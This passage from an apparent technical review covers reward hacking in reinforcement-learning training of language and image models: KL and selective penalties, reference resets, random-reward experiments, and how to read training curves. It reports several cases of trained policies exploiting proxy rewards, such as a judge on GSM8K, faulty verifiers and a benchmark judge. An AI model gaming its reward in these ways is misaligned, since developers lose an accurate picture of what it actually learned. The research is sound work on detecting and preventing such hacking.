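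The collapse with the judge is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. Accuracy without a penalty peaked early and then fell, so a penalty that kept the policy near that peak would look very good at the end of the run. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow instructions against a learned reward model and stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano had supplied the reward model's preference data, and it also judged the final responses:

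| Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty helped at all three sizes even though the unpenalised runs also stopped early. The training algorithm may explain why this result differs from Gao and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs used PPO, which already slowed the policy's movement, while Ackermann and colleagues' runs had no such limit. The models, the data and how carefully the penalty was tuned also differed, so this explanation needs to be tested directly.

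The paper also reports a result that does not fully fit the earlier calculation, in which resetting the reference model amounts to using a smaller coefficient. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Resets raised the trained model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no coefficient tested with a fixed reference model did as well.

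The calculation covers only the optimum, but in practice the path training takes to it also matters. When the researchers kept training after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the proxy became better at predicting the larger model's preferences between the policy's responses. They conclude that resets helped by moving the policy to a region where the proxy was more accurate. However, resets made little difference for the largest Qwen model on this task (82.5% without them and 82.0% with them) and did worse than an ordinary penalty for two of the three models in the table above.

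### Adding other evidence to the penalty

An ordinary penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. He et al. tested their selective penalty on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using two proxy rewards. One measured how accurately the image displayed requested text. The other, GenEval, checked details such as the number and position of objects. The selective penalty uses two other reward models to decide which images to penalise.

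HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences, provided a separate measure of image quality. It played no part in training or in choosing which images to penalise. Each cell below gives the proxy reward first and the HPSv3 score second:

| Method | Text task | GenEval task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 / 9.70 | 0.63 / 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 / 8.32 | 0.94 / 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 / 9.89 | 0.81 / 10.17 |
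| Selective method | 0.92 / 9.75 | 0.95 / 9.27 |

Without a penalty, the images displayed the right text but became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The uniform penalty preserved image quality best, but the policy earned less proxy reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the penalty's benefit came from the policy learning less in the same number of steps.

The result is clearer for the selective method, which reached the same proxy reward on the text task as training without a penalty but scored 1.43 points higher on quality. Restraining the policy cannot easily explain this difference on its own, since both policies did equally well on the proxy. But the method also resets its reference model and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others, so the gain may not come entirely from the selective penalty. On GenEval, image quality still fell below its starting level.

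Laidlaw and colleagues found that regularisation helped in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a language model trained on human preferences. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true reward was based on total commuting time. The two were correlated under ordinary driving, but a policy trained only on speed led to longer commutes than the reference policy did. In the other three settings, training without a penalty also produced policies that earned less true reward than the reference policy.

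Keeping the policy's occupancy measure close to that of the reference policy improved true reward in all four. Penalising differences between action probabilities was hard to tune in some of them, because a penalty strong enough to stop the hacking also stopped most of the improvement, as in the insulin results above.

These experiments suggest that a penalty is most useful when the proxy is easy to exploit and the reference model already behaves fairly well, and least useful when the reward is accurate and the reference model is poor, as with the small model and the answer-checking program. The benefit also depends heavily on the coefficient, which is harder for developers to choose if they lack the measurements of the intended outcome that these researchers had.

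### Random rewards

A test score can rise even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Similar training produced little improvement in Llama and OLMo models.

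The researchers argue that training strengthened a useful habit the model already had, writing Python code as part of its reasoning. Before training, the model did this in about 65% of its answers, and those answers tended to be more accurate than the rest. After training, it did so in more than 90%.

Random rewards should have no such effect on average, since every response is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage. The proposed explanation is that clipping breaks this symmetry. When a token's probability ratio is above 1.2, only negative advantages contribute a gradient, so the average update lowers the token's probability. When the ratio is below 0.8, only positive advantages contribute, so the average update raises it.

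The probability ratio of a rare token can pass either clipping bound. If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, its ratio can fall below the lower bound of 0.8, but it cannot reach the upper bound because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits the ratio to 1.11. Clipping can therefore push the token's probability up but not down. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues found that the consistent gains disappeared when they removed clipping or made only one update per batch.

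Later work disputes how much this explains. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards reliably improved performance. In *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) agree that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, but find that lower entropy alone is not enough to improve accuracy.

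Clipping and memorisation could both contribute, since strengthening likely responses would help most on problems whose answers the model already knows. Either way, the gain on MATH-500 was not evidence that the reward measured mathematical ability. A control run with random rewards is a good way to check whether a gain depends on what the reward measures. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

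### Reading training curves

Training programs usually record the reward, the KL divergence, the share of clipped tokens and the size of the gradient. These curves help detect unstable training, but each has more than one possible explanation.

The KL divergence from the reference model shows how quickly the policy is moving. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a steep curve does not necessarily indicate trouble. A sudden change from a run's usual pattern is more informative. Developers who have graded responses throughout one run can use the divergence at which quality peaked as a rough stopping point for a very similar run. They would need new grades after changing the reward model or the training method, because either change can move the peak.

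The share of clipped tokens depends on the clipping rule, and GSPO showed that a high share is not bad in itself. If the share rises suddenly within a run, the updates may have become larger, or the sampler's and trainer's probabilities may differ more. A share of zero may mean only that the system makes one update per batch, as in the runs where the policy hacked the GSM8K judge.

A falling proxy reward is a clear sign of a problem, since training is failing at its own objective, but a rising one is much harder to interpret. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, two learning rates produced almost the same final verifier reward. However, the wrong answer's share of the total probability assigned to accepted answers rose by 3 percentage points with the lower rate and by 60 with the higher rate.

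The same researchers compared two repairs to a faulty verifier. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted for every problem, and the other removed the same number of errors scattered across problems. At the higher learning rate, true accuracy was 38 points higher after the first repair. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in both cases, so the reward curve would not have shown which repair worked better.

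An increase in the size of the gradient may warn of reward hacking. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs with the GSM8K judge, the gradient grew as the hacking began. But it also jumped after every reset of the reference model, when the policy was learning normally, and gradients often grow when training becomes unstable. An increase is a good reason to read some responses, but a steady gradient does not show that the reward is sound.

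To learn whether the policy achieves the intended outcome, developers need a measurement that training has not optimised. Without one, Qi and colleagues would probably have chosen a later, worse checkpoint in the learned-reward-model experiment described earlier.

The separate measurement should also have different flaws from the reward. Arena-Hard-V2 used a different judge and different prompts from those in training, yet Liu and colleagues' policy got undeservedly high scores on it with the strategy it had already learned. MATH-500 was a poor test of random rewards because the model had apparently memorised many of the questions. New problems and human graders are safer, particularly if the graders read whole responses instead of looking only at scores.

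Reading a few responses can reveal a common exploit. If 14% of responses use it, a random sample of 20 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Finding rare exploits requires far larger samples or a targeted search.

A separate test also becomes less useful each time developers use it to choose a checkpoint or a penalty coefficient. Picking the best of 20 settings is a mild form of best-of-$n$ sampling, and it favours settings that benefit from the test's errors. Developers should measure the selected model's final performance on a test they have not used for any of these choices.
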